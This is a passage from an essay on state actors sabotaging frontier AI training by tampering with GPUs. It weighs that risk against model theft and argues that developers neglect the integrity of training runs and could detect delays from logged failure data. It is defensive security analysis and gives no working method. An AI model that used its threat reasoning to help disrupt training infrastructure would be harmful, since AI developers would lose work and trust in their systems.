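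The saboteur also has to weigh the risk of exposure. The estimates above suggest a likely gain of hours or days per run, while altering chips before delivery could take years of preparation and cause a serious crisis if discovered. The same access might be worth more for stealing the model, which could close a gap of months at once. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, given the security in place when they wrote. A state that can steal the model has little reason to use its access to crash GPUs instead.

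### Why nobody may be looking

Banerjee and Aarne consider it "quite plausible" that attackers would introduce bugs or inefficiencies to slow down AI training, especially during an intense arms race, but they leave such attacks outside their analysis. When they wrote, they thought states were unlikely to invest heavily in making models worse, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet essential to weapons development. They found it plausible, however, that AI would become central to weapons in the near future, in which case they would expect states to attempt sabotage.

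They also argue more broadly that companies and governments neglect integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly altered a model or the systems that train it. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep their systems running, and a RAND report on securing model weights gives them guidance on preventing theft. Banerjee argues in a separate essay that no equivalent framework exists for integrity.

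ByteDance and Google check their arithmetic during training because hardware errors waste money, so commercial incentives have produced some protection for the integrity of training runs. Those incentives give a company much less reason to find out whether someone altered a faulty GPU.

The lack of known sabotage cases is weak reassurance. Banerjee points out that successful sabotage is the kind least likely to become public, since attackers have no reason to advertise it and victims are reluctant to admit it. But this is not evidence that secret attacks have happened.

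He also suspects that developers may be moving too fast to run checks they could already perform, such as comparing a model's weights and loss with saved checkpoints. The same concern applies to hardware. An operator that records the cause of each failure, the length of each restart and the speed of each step has most of the data needed to notice the delays estimated here, but someone still has to compare those records across machines, suppliers and runs.
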